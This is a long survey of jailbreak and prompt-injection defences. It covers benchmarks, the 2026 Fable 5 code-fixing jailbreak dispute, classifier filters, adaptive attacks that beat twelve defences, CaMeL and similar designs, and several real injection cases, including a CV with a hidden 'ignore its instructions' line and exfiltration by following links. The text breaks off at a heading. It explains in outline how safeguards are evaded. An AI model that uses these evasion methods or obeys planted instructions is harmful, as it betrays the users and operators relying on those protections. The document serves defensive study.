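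Souly and colleagues built the StrongREJECT benchmark in 2024 to score how useful jailbroken models' answers were. They found that earlier methods had substantially overstated the jailbreaks' success compared with human judgements. Some jailbreaks got past the refusal but also made the model's answers worse. Wei and colleagues had earlier counted any on-topic answer as a success without checking its accuracy, though they noted that the answers often seemed informative.

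Jailbreaking may weaken the newest models less than older ones. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* found, as its title indicates, that they remain competent after a jailbreak. A useless answer from a jailbroken older model is therefore poor evidence that a newer one would be harmless.

Judges can also make attacks look weaker than they are. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* measures how much jailbreaks increase the share of unsafe replies. The average increase was 7.57 percentage points, down from 19.8 in the previous version, but the new version uses different models, attacks and judges, so the drop does not necessarily show an improvement. Three of the five large systems gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. They may have recognised the disguises or failed to understand the requests, or the judge may have been unable to read replies written in code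 and marked them safe. Among the three more openly accessible systems, the average increase was about 21 points, close to the old result.

Another error favours defenders. Rando and colleagues point out that if a defence filters replies with a model similar to the judge, the filter and the judge will tend to make the same mistakes. The filter then removes nearly every reply the judge would have counted as harmful, so the defence gets an almost perfect score while harmful replies that both miss still reach the user.

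### A request to fix code

In June 2026 a dispute over whether a jailbreak was serious took two commercial AI models offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which only a few trusted partners could use because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had extra safeguards, including *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests.

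Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's refusals. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read their report at Anthropic's request and describes it in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. By her account, the researchers gave the model code with known or deliberately planted flaws. It refused to review the code for security issues but fixed it when asked. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the results into scripts that tested the repairs.

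Programmers ask models to fix code every day. But Kahn (2026) explains in *'Fix this code'* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to learn where the flaws are.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June. The next day the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

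Officials presented the finding as a serious failure that Anthropic had dismissed. According to the administration, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities, Fox Business reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the jailbreak minor and refused to fix it, Semafor reports in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. A senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

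Anthropic disputed the danger, and a source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything. The source said the first call gave no details, only a demand to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" that had revealed a few minor, previously known flaws. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a wide range of forbidden requests.

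Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that three less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the same flaws. The Amazon report also demonstrated how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce that demonstration.

Moussouris went further and denied that the safeguards had been bypassed at all, arguing that defenders need a model to find, fix and test flaws. About 100 security professionals signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls. By Moussouris's account they had not read the report, so their support is better evidence of how much defenders wanted the model than of what the report contained.

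Anthropic has the stronger case on the technical question. It named the models it had tested and described what they could do, while the officials gave no comparable detail for their claim about full hacking abilities. Anthropic also had a large commercial interest in the answer. The accounts of the phone calls conflict and rest mostly on anonymous sources, so it is hard to know who refused what.

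The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Moussouris had predicted such a drawback, writing that any attempt at a fix "would only weaken the model for defense". She later complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

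Anthropic then published the four categories its classifiers are meant to distinguish:

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | writing ransomware | block |
| High-risk dual use | finding flaws that other available models cannot easily find | block |
| Low-risk dual use | finding flaws that other tools can already find | allow many, block a large fraction as a precaution |
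| Benign | fixing simple or already identified flaws | allow |

The request in the Amazon report fits more than one row. Fixing a known flaw is benign, but if the model isn't given the flaw's location, it first has to do the work in the second or third row. Which row applies depends on how hard the flaw is to find, and a classifier that reads the request beforehand may be unable to predict that. The user's purpose is even harder to establish, because an attacker and a defender can send the same code with the same words.

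The boundary between the second and third rows also moves whenever another company releases a better model. Ratings on Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity likewise depend on what other tools exist. The scale scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. If the first score is zero, the jailbreak counts as informational, whatever the other scores are.

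Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have received a high score for capability gain. The same finding would score zero today because every scanner now detects the flaw. Judging a jailbreak on this scale therefore requires knowing what every other available tool can do at the time, as well as reading the model's reply.

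## How jailbreak defences have held up

Nobody has an exact rule for what a model must never produce, so developers mostly train their defences on examples. Large companies combine several kinds of defence, each of which depends on a different assumption.

| Defence | What it does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | teaches the model to decline harmful requests | the model will recognise such requests in forms it did not see in training |
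| Training on known attacks | adds jailbreaks, with refusals as the right answer | new jailbreaks will resemble old ones |
| Changes to internal representations | disrupts the model's processing when it starts to produce harmful text | harmful answers leave a recognisable pattern inside the model, whatever the prompt |
| Filters on input and output | use a separate classifier to block requests or replies | the filter can understand whatever the model can |
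| Account monitoring | looks for suspicious patterns over many requests | attackers need many tries and cannot easily get new accounts |

Companies run filters and monitoring on their own servers, outside the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter refusal policy for accounts OpenAI considers higher-risk. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests.

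### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Designers of jailbreak defences have usually tested them on fixed lists of old attacks, or with general-purpose search programs given little computing power. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of twelve defences. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero.

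Only two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly target jailbreaks. The other ten mainly target prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model processes, but they rely on similar ideas.

| Defence | Approach | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| RPO | adds protective instructions to the prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | trains the model to interrupt harmful processing | 100% |
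| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | mark or repeat the trusted instructions | above 95% |
| StruQ | trains on attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | trains on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | filter the text | above 90% |
| PIGuard | filters the text | 71% |
| MELON | runs the model twice and compares its actions | 95% |
| Data Sentinel | checks whether the input distracts a second model | bypassed in every case |

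These figures come from different benchmarks, so they cannot be used to rank the defences, but they show that the original tests were weak evidence that the defences worked. MetaSecAlign, for example, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a standard set of attacks.

Nasr and colleagues found that the same kinds of attack worked whether or not a model had protective instructions. Training on attacks also failed, which they compare with the history of image classifiers, where only training that kept generating new attacks gave lasting robustness. Combining several filters did not stop their attacks either. Many of the inputs that got through looked harmless, so a stricter filter would also have blocked more legitimate text.

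People were still better attackers than programs. More than 500 people joined an online competition and together broke every defence they were given, often with limited information about how it worked. On a subset of the tasks, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. Pooling the best efforts of hundreds of people favours the humans in this comparison, but a real defence also has to withstand whoever is best at attacking it.

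The study did not measure how much computing power the attacks needed. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of it, because they wanted to know whether each defence worked at all. In their view, a defence is not really secure if an attacker can break it with a day of computing on a cluster of AI chips. A company trying to stop ordinary criminals might still find such a defence useful.

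### Filters trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's best-known jailbreak defence. The "constitution" is a set of rules in ordinary language about which content is harmful and which is acceptable. Such rules might allow a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. Anthropic turns the rules into filters in three steps:

1. A language model writes large numbers of example requests and replies that fall on either side of the rules.
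2. Developers vary the examples, for instance by translating them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. They train one classifier to check the user's input and another to check the reply as the model writes it, so that the system can stop partway through. A large pool of harmless text helps to limit false alarms.

When a new threat appears, the developers can change a rule and generate new examples. The rules resemble a security property, but the classifiers learn only an approximation of them.

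Anthropic reported that a prototype of its jailbreak filters withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, though it refused too many harmless requests and took a lot of computation. In automated tests, a revised version cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by about 23%.

Anthropic then ran a public demonstration for a week in February 2025, challenging people to get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. About 340 people took part, spending an estimated 3,700 hours in total. Four got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The prototype's long record was therefore a poor guide to what a larger group would find in the more practical version.

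In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) began the next version by looking for weaknesses in the old one. Some attackers scattered a request among harmless material and had the model reassemble it. Others got the model to disguise its reply, so that a filter that saw only the reply could not tell what it was about. These attacks also made the model less competent. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of hard science questions, but it scored 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The gap between the two attacks suggests that a better disguise might reduce the model's competence even less.

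The new filter reads the reply together with the request. This made it harder to fool but required 50% more computation, so Cunningham and colleagues put a check that needs less in front of it. This check, a *linear probe*, takes the numbers the model has already computed while writing, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results. In their example, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a stronger classifier, and the final decision on that portion combines both scores.

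The table shows successive versions. A "serious break" is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attack queries | Serious breaks | Computing cost (old filters = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
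| Filter that reads both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system. Their one serious break took 30 hours to find, and none of their attacks worked on all eight questions.

The fall in cost is convincing, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the old system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 serious breaks. If breaks occur at random, the chance of no more than one is e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7), or about 12%, so luck could explain the difference. The systems also protected different models, and the testers' questions and rewards changed over time.

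Other attackers did better than those in the bounty programme. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside experts used automated tools and considerable effort to find universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier version. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### How long a jailbreak takes

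The AI Security Institute also measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in effort between two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's attack team, gives the times as about 10 minutes and 7 hours. The experts eventually broke every system they tested.

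The 40-fold figure compares two models on particular kinds of request, so it is not a general rate of progress. Protection can also vary widely within a single model. The team needed about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful requests. More capable models were not much harder to break, as capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies attributes the gains to the effort and money developers put into safeguards, which suggests that developers could extend these gains to other topics, but that better models will not bring them automatically.

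In May 2026, News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute's team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 the next month, it said a bounty programme had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. The institute, however, had made progress towards one in a brief test.

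Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, gives more detail about outside tests of its protections against hacking. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and could not get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. But its testers reported ten sessions in which they split a forbidden task into pieces that Anthropic's policy allowed. In four of these, they produced a working exploit with help from a second, less capable model. Glukhov and colleagues had already described in theory how harmless answers can add up to a harmful one. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results unaided, which would make these cases less serious, but it reports no test of this.

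Another company, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker on 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful information on only two, both dual-use. Anthropic used its own automated attacker, which can make up to 400 calls to the model per task, and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. A real attacker might make many more calls.

OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of hacking-related jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company retested jailbreaks from earlier rounds and searched for new ones with automated attackers.

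Retesting old jailbreaks is useful, but mostly shows whether developers have dealt with the known ones. 0DIN, a company that pays people for jailbreaks, reports such a test in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*. Of the jailbreaks in its collection, 130 worked on one Claude model, 91 on a later one and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 test ended early, and 0DIN expected people to find more jailbreaks once the model was available again.

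Outsiders' claims need checking too. In June 2026 a researcher shared what looked like dangerous answers from Fable 5. According to Kovacs, Anthropic concluded that some had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. It is easy to misattribute answers because Fable 5 passes suspicious requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the same arrangement for the version released in November.

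### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A low attack success rate can be misleading if an attacker is able to keep trying. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a jailbreak works once in 1,000 tries on average, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, because the chance of failing every time is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

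| Tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

If an attacker has a 63% chance of getting past a filter in 1,000 tries, a company can reduce that chance to 2% by closing the account after 20 failed tries, without improving the filter. But an attacker with 50 accounts still gets 1,000 tries, so the limit works only if accounts are expensive or the company can tell that the same person controls them.

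Monitoring is less predictable than a fixed limit. Suppose the company has a probability q of closing the account after each failed try. Let P be the chance that the attacker succeeds before losing the account. The attacker either succeeds at once, or fails, keeps the account and is back at the start:

P = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)P

which gives

P = p / (p + q − pq)

Better detection of failed jailbreak attempts can matter as much as a better filter. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, and the company catches 5% of failed attempts and bans the accounts behind them, an account has about a 2% chance of succeeding before it is banned. An attacker would then need about 51 accounts on average. If the company catches only 1% of failed attempts, the chance rises to about 9% and the attacker needs about 11 accounts.

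Real attempts are rarely independent. Some prompts may never work, however often the attacker repeats them. If half of all prompts never work and the other half work once in 500 tries, the average success rate is still 0.1%, but an attacker who picks one prompt and repeats it 1,000 times has only a 43% chance of success. Attackers can also learn from each refusal and improve the next attempt, which raises their chances above what the formula predicts. Once they have a universal jailbreak, later requests may succeed almost every time, and they can share the method.

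Layered defences protect less when the layers miss the same attacks. Suppose a model's own refusals, an input filter and an output filter each miss 1% of attacks. One attack in a million gets past all three if their mistakes are independent, but one in 100 does if they all miss the same attacks. Attackers look for inputs that get past every layer, so the average overlap on ordinary attacks may be a poor guide to how well the combined defence will hold up.

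If attackers can tell which layer stopped them, and a trick that beats one layer still works while they look for a way past the next, getting past three layers might take about 300 tries instead of a million.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers. Pairing the probe with a classifier also blocked more attacks than pairing two classifiers. This is good evidence for combining different kinds of filter, but nobody had designed those earlier attacks to fool the new pair.

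### Is a higher attack cost enough?

Anthropic accepts that it probably cannot prevent every universal jailbreak. It says it aims to make the remaining ones slow and difficult enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. By that standard, the increase in attack time from minutes to hours is progress. Many people who would try for ten minutes will not try for seven hours, and a longer attack gives the company more chances to notice it. The newer filters also need little enough computation to run on all traffic and refuse few harmless requests, so companies have less reason to switch them off.

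Sceptics could argue that closed, layered systems hide worst cases that nobody has solved. When an outsider's attack fails, they cannot easily tell whether the model resisted it, a filter blocked it or the company had restricted the account. Rando and colleagues warned that this makes the defences hard to study. Companies publish some results for individual layers. For example, OpenAI's 91.5% figure appears to describe the model's own refusals, but outsiders cannot repeat the test layer by layer.

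At 40 hours a week, the 1,736 hours of testing amount to only about ten months of work for one person, which a government or a large criminal group could easily afford. Hours of human effort may also become a poor measure of what an attack requires as programs take over the search, because an automated attack could be expensive to develop but cost little to run again.

Making jailbreaks harder helps more against some harms than others. Someone running a large fraud needs the model's help repeatedly, so a company that notices after the first few successes can still prevent most of the damage. But someone who wants instructions for a weapon may need only one good set of answers, and closing the account afterwards does not take them back. The sceptical reading is therefore most worrying for the topics on which companies have built their strongest defences. The evidence suggests that jailbreaks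 on those topics have become harder for most people, but it does not show that they are too hard for a determined group.

### Open-weight models

Several of these defences are of little use for *open-weight* models, whose parameters the developer has published. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own computers without the filters, and no company can see their requests or close their account. If each try independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, an attacker who makes 5,000 tries is almost certain to succeed at least once.

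Davies reports that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. That may understate the gap, because someone with the weights does not need a jailbreak. They can remove the internal direction that controls refusal, as Arditi and colleagues did, or retrain the model on examples in which it complies. The developer can release a safer version but cannot recall copies already downloaded.

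Open-weight models can also weaken the protection of closed ones. In the Trajectory Labs tests, a second model supplied the steps that Fable 5.1 would not. An attacker could get those steps from an open-weight model with its refusals removed, and the closed model's developer would see only the harmless-looking requests.

The remaining defences have to be in the parameters and survive retraining. One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering out text related to biological weapons. Their models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of such text, far more than earlier protections had withstood, but could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt. Filtering is also harder to apply to hacking, because much of what an attacker needs is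 ordinary programming knowledge.

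## Prompt injection: limiting what a deceived model can do

In *prompt injection*, a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads on the user's behalf, whereas in a jailbreak the attacker is the user. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model whether a CV meets the requirements for a job. The candidate has put hidden text in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. If the model obeys, the recruiter gets the candidate's chosen answer instead of an assessment of the CV.

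The recruiter wants this attack to fail, whereas a user who writes a jailbreak wants it to succeed. The harm from a jailbreak is usually text that the model should have refused to write. Prompt injection matters most for *agents*, models that can use tools to send email, change files or spend money. A sentence asking for the latest invoices to go to a certain address does harm only when an agent sends them.

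Developers have trained models to resist these attacks, with partial success. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. As with jailbreaks, repeated attempts make success more likely. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, where an automated attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, a hundred would have given about 99%, so some targets were much harder than others.

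### No parameterised query inside a model

Simon Willison named prompt injection in 2022. He took the name from SQL injection because in both cases a program joins trusted instructions and untrusted text into one string (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). The name encourages hope for a similar fix.

David C considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous. A parameterised query works because the database handles commands and values differently. A language model predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can put markers around untrusted text and train the model to ignore instructions there, but ignoring them is only learned behaviour, and the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues overcame defences of both kinds. David C concludes that developers may never be able to rule out prompt injection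 as they can SQL injection.

David C suggests treating the model instead as a *confused deputy*, a program that a less privileged user tricks into misusing its own privileges. For example, an office print service that can read every file is a confused deputy if it prints a salary letter for an employee who isn't allowed to open it. The service can prevent this by checking the permissions of whoever made the request. A model can't do this reliably, because it can't always tell whose request it is following. David C therefore calls it "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit what the system can do after someone has deceived the model.

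One simple rule, from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading text from some party should have only that party's privileges. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could. This is safe, but it rules out much of what people want an email assistant to do.

### CaMeL, step by step

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented CaMeL, which is meant to keep more of the assistant's usefulness. Its designers included Carlini and Tramèr, who had spent years breaking other people's defences.

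The design builds on a two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023. A *privileged* model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A *quarantined* model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. It stores its results under names such as "summary 1", which the privileged model can pass on without seeing the results themselves.

The CaMeL paper identifies a gap in this design. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then carries out its original plan but sends the document to the attacker.

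CaMeL closes the gap by tracking where each piece of data came from. Take a simpler request, to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model, or planner, writes a short program, roughly like this:

```
message = latest_email()
address = quarantined_model("Bob's address", message)
send_email(to=address, text="See you at the meeting tomorrow")
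```

An *interpreter*, an ordinary program with no language model in it, then runs the lines one at a time:

1. It fetches the email and labels `message` as coming from an outside source.
2. It passes the message to the quarantined model, which may return only something in the form of an email address.
3. It gives `address` the same label as `message`, because one came from the other.
4. Before sending anything, it looks up the policy for `send_email`, which in this example requires a trusted recipient. If the address is on the user's list of trusted contacts, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter asks the user to approve it.

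Suppose the email contains hidden instructions to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. The planner never reads them, and although the quarantined model reads them and may follow them, it can only return an address. The attacker can't add a line to the program, and an unknown address triggers the check in step 4. At worst, the reminder goes to the wrong trusted contact.

*CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension, describes the two models as protection against control-flow attacks and the labels as protection against data-flow attacks. Defenders of C programs face the same two problems, since control-flow integrity doesn't stop data-only attacks.

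CaMeL's security property is therefore defined without reference to known attacks. Untrusted text may supply values but never choose actions, and each value may go only where a policy allows. CaMeL enforces this property outside the model. As Narisetty and colleagues point out, this is the reference monitor that Anderson described in 1972, applied to an agent's tools.

### What CaMeL costs

The main test was AgentDojo, a set of 97 office and household tasks with 629 cases that combine a task with an attack. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent of the same kind, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted its attacks to each defence and found CaMeL the most effective of ten overall, although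 on four of five models it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed.

AgentDojo suits a system that plans in advance, so a loss of seven points there may understate the loss on other tasks. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, counted only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks in which the agent has to change its plan because of what it finds. They wrote 60 new tasks that all involve such a change, for example because a website requires a one-time code halfway through. The table gives some of their results with GPT-4o.

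| Defence | What it does | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53% | 38% |
| Spotlighting | marks untrusted text | 55% | 28% |
| PIGuard | filters untrusted text | 10% | 2% |
| Progent | limits which tools the agent may use | 7% | 2% |
| DRIFT | plans ahead, but can approve changes | 30% | 1% |
| CaMeL | fixes the program in advance | 0% | 0% |

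CaMeL's perfect security score means little here because an agent that completes no tasks is easy to protect. Li and colleagues designed the tasks to expose this weakness, so ordinary users would see a smaller drop in completed tasks. They also used only one standard attack, which probably makes the filters look more effective than they are.

The design is inflexible partly because its plans are simple. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts it to agents that operate a screen, using plans with loops and branches for what the agent might find. But the planner still has to foresee each branch. Narisetty and colleagues think the deepest open problem in this approach is handling tasks where outside text has to determine the action. For example, if a user asks an assistant to add any meeting invitations in their email to the calendar, the senders are supposed to influence what the assistant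 does.

### What CaMeL misses

CaMeL protects actions, and attacks that only change text are explicitly outside its scope. If someone hides instructions in a report, the quarantined model may write a misleading summary, and the user may act on it.

Labels can also miss information that leaks through a program's behaviour. Suppose a program checks a private value and visits a website only if the value is "yes". The program sends no private data, but whoever runs the website learns the value from the visit. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two leaks of this general kind against their own system, including one that used error messages. The TENEX password checker leaked information in much the same way.

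The user also has to maintain the policies and approve the exceptions. Willison worries that people who see too many requests will start approving everything. Willison (2026), in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, describes an Anthropic study that supports this. Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers and slipped one clearly dangerous command into the requests each of them reviewed. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. A policy that relies on the user's judgement may therefore be much weaker than the interpreter that enforces it.

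Few outsiders have tested defences of this type as hard as they have tested filters. Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permissions. Progent reduced the success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They acknowledge that the low rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence, and the history of image classifiers supports that caution. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%.

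Proofs would be better evidence than benchmarks, which "cannot show that no attack succeeds" (*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, 2026). *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a computer-checked proof for the software that runs an agent and calls its model. The theorem is a form of non-interference, the idea that Guarnieri and colleagues adapted for speculative execution. It covers label tracking, but somebody still has to attach the right label when data first enter the system.

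### Six patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that anyone can secure a general-purpose agent with current models. They ask instead which useful agents people can build safely now. Their rule is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful effects. They offer six ways to achieve this, at least in part:

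| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | get the wrong listed action chosen, if the attacker can influence the request |
| Plan, then execute | the agent fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted | change the content, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | a separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | change the answer about the attacker's own document |
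| Dual LLM | one model has the tools, another reads the untrusted text | change the values that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | the planner writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | the system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | influence the steps before the removal |

The map-reduce pattern solves most of the problem in the NCSC's example. The system gives each CV to a separate model, which may return only a score or a few fixed fields, such as years of experience. Ordinary code then ranks the candidates. A candidate who hides instructions in their CV can still raise their own score, much as they could by lying, but can't lower anyone else's.

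Recruiters may also want a written summary, which gives an attacker more opportunity. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that the privileged model write a template from the recruiter's request and the job advertisement. The template might say that candidate X is the best because they have "Y years of experience more than the others". Separate models then extract the numbers from the CVs. A false number in a CV can still end up in the summary, but a hidden instruction can't reach the model that writes the template.

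### What companies shipped in 2026

In May 2026 Microsoft added a labelling system called FIDES to its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports for a software project. An outsider files a report with hidden instructions to read a file of passwords and post it as a public comment. FIDES labels the report "untrusted" and the password file "private". The model may be deceived and read the file, but the toolkit then blocks the public comment because the agent has read private material.

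Labels can also stop leaks when there is no attacker. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has asked about them. Each email carries a list of the people who may read it. A reply based on both emails may go only to people on both lists:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

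The agent therefore can't send the reply to Marco without asking Alex.

FIDES is experimental, and developers have to switch it on. If they forget to label a source, FIDES treats it as trusted and public, which is unsafe. Once an agent has read anything untrusted, the rest of its session normally counts as untrusted, so FIDES may block harmless actions.

OpenAI chose a blunter restriction for ChatGPT. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes an optional setting that limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so that the model can't send data out by visiting an attacker's website. Users also lose agent mode, deep research and file downloads, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*. The setting reached personal accounts in June. Willison (2026) notes in *OpenAI Help* that hidden instructions can still enter the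 conversation and make the answers wrong.

Google's Chrome browser uses a second model to review the actions its agent proposes. Google says CaMeL partly inspired the design. According to Google Cloud, the reviewer receives only a description of the proposed action, not the text of the web page. This removes the easiest way to deceive the reviewer. But the reviewer is still a language model making a judgement, so it can't offer the same guarantee as a fixed rule.

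Fixed rules can have holes too. Anthropic allowed Claude's browsing tool to open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already opened. This was meant to stop attackers from getting Claude to put private facts into a web address. Willison reports that in July Ayush Paul got around the rule with a site full of links, where the sequence Claude followed spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on opened pages. The new rule stops every attack that depends on such links, which retraining a filter on one more example would not do.

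Anthropic relies more on a model's judgement in Claude Code, its programming agent. Since August, the default mode for most subscribers has used a classifier to decide which commands may run. In a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent models. If the attempts were independent, this would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. But they covered only 72 scenarios, so the uncertainty is larger.

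Later that month the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on this mode that worked about 80% of the time. It got the agent to unpack an archive and run a program that loaded a malicious file from the archive. A reader of Willison's blog post objected that this was not really prompt injection, because the model never followed hidden instructions, and Willison agreed. The distinction matters for counting attacks, but not for the harm to someone whose computer is running the attacker's code. Rehberger recommends running such agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no access to passwords, which limits the damage from either kind of attack.

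Other products still lack a general defence. In July, Håkon Måløy showed that hidden instructions in a Word document could get Microsoft's Copilot to copy them into new documents, which spread them further. Microsoft had been given 144 days to respond, but according to Willison, no mitigation yet covered the whole class of attacks. Researchers are measuring the problem regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists repeated rounds of the public competition up to August, followed by a three-week contest against agents as companies deploy them.

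### Does the approach work for jailbreaks?

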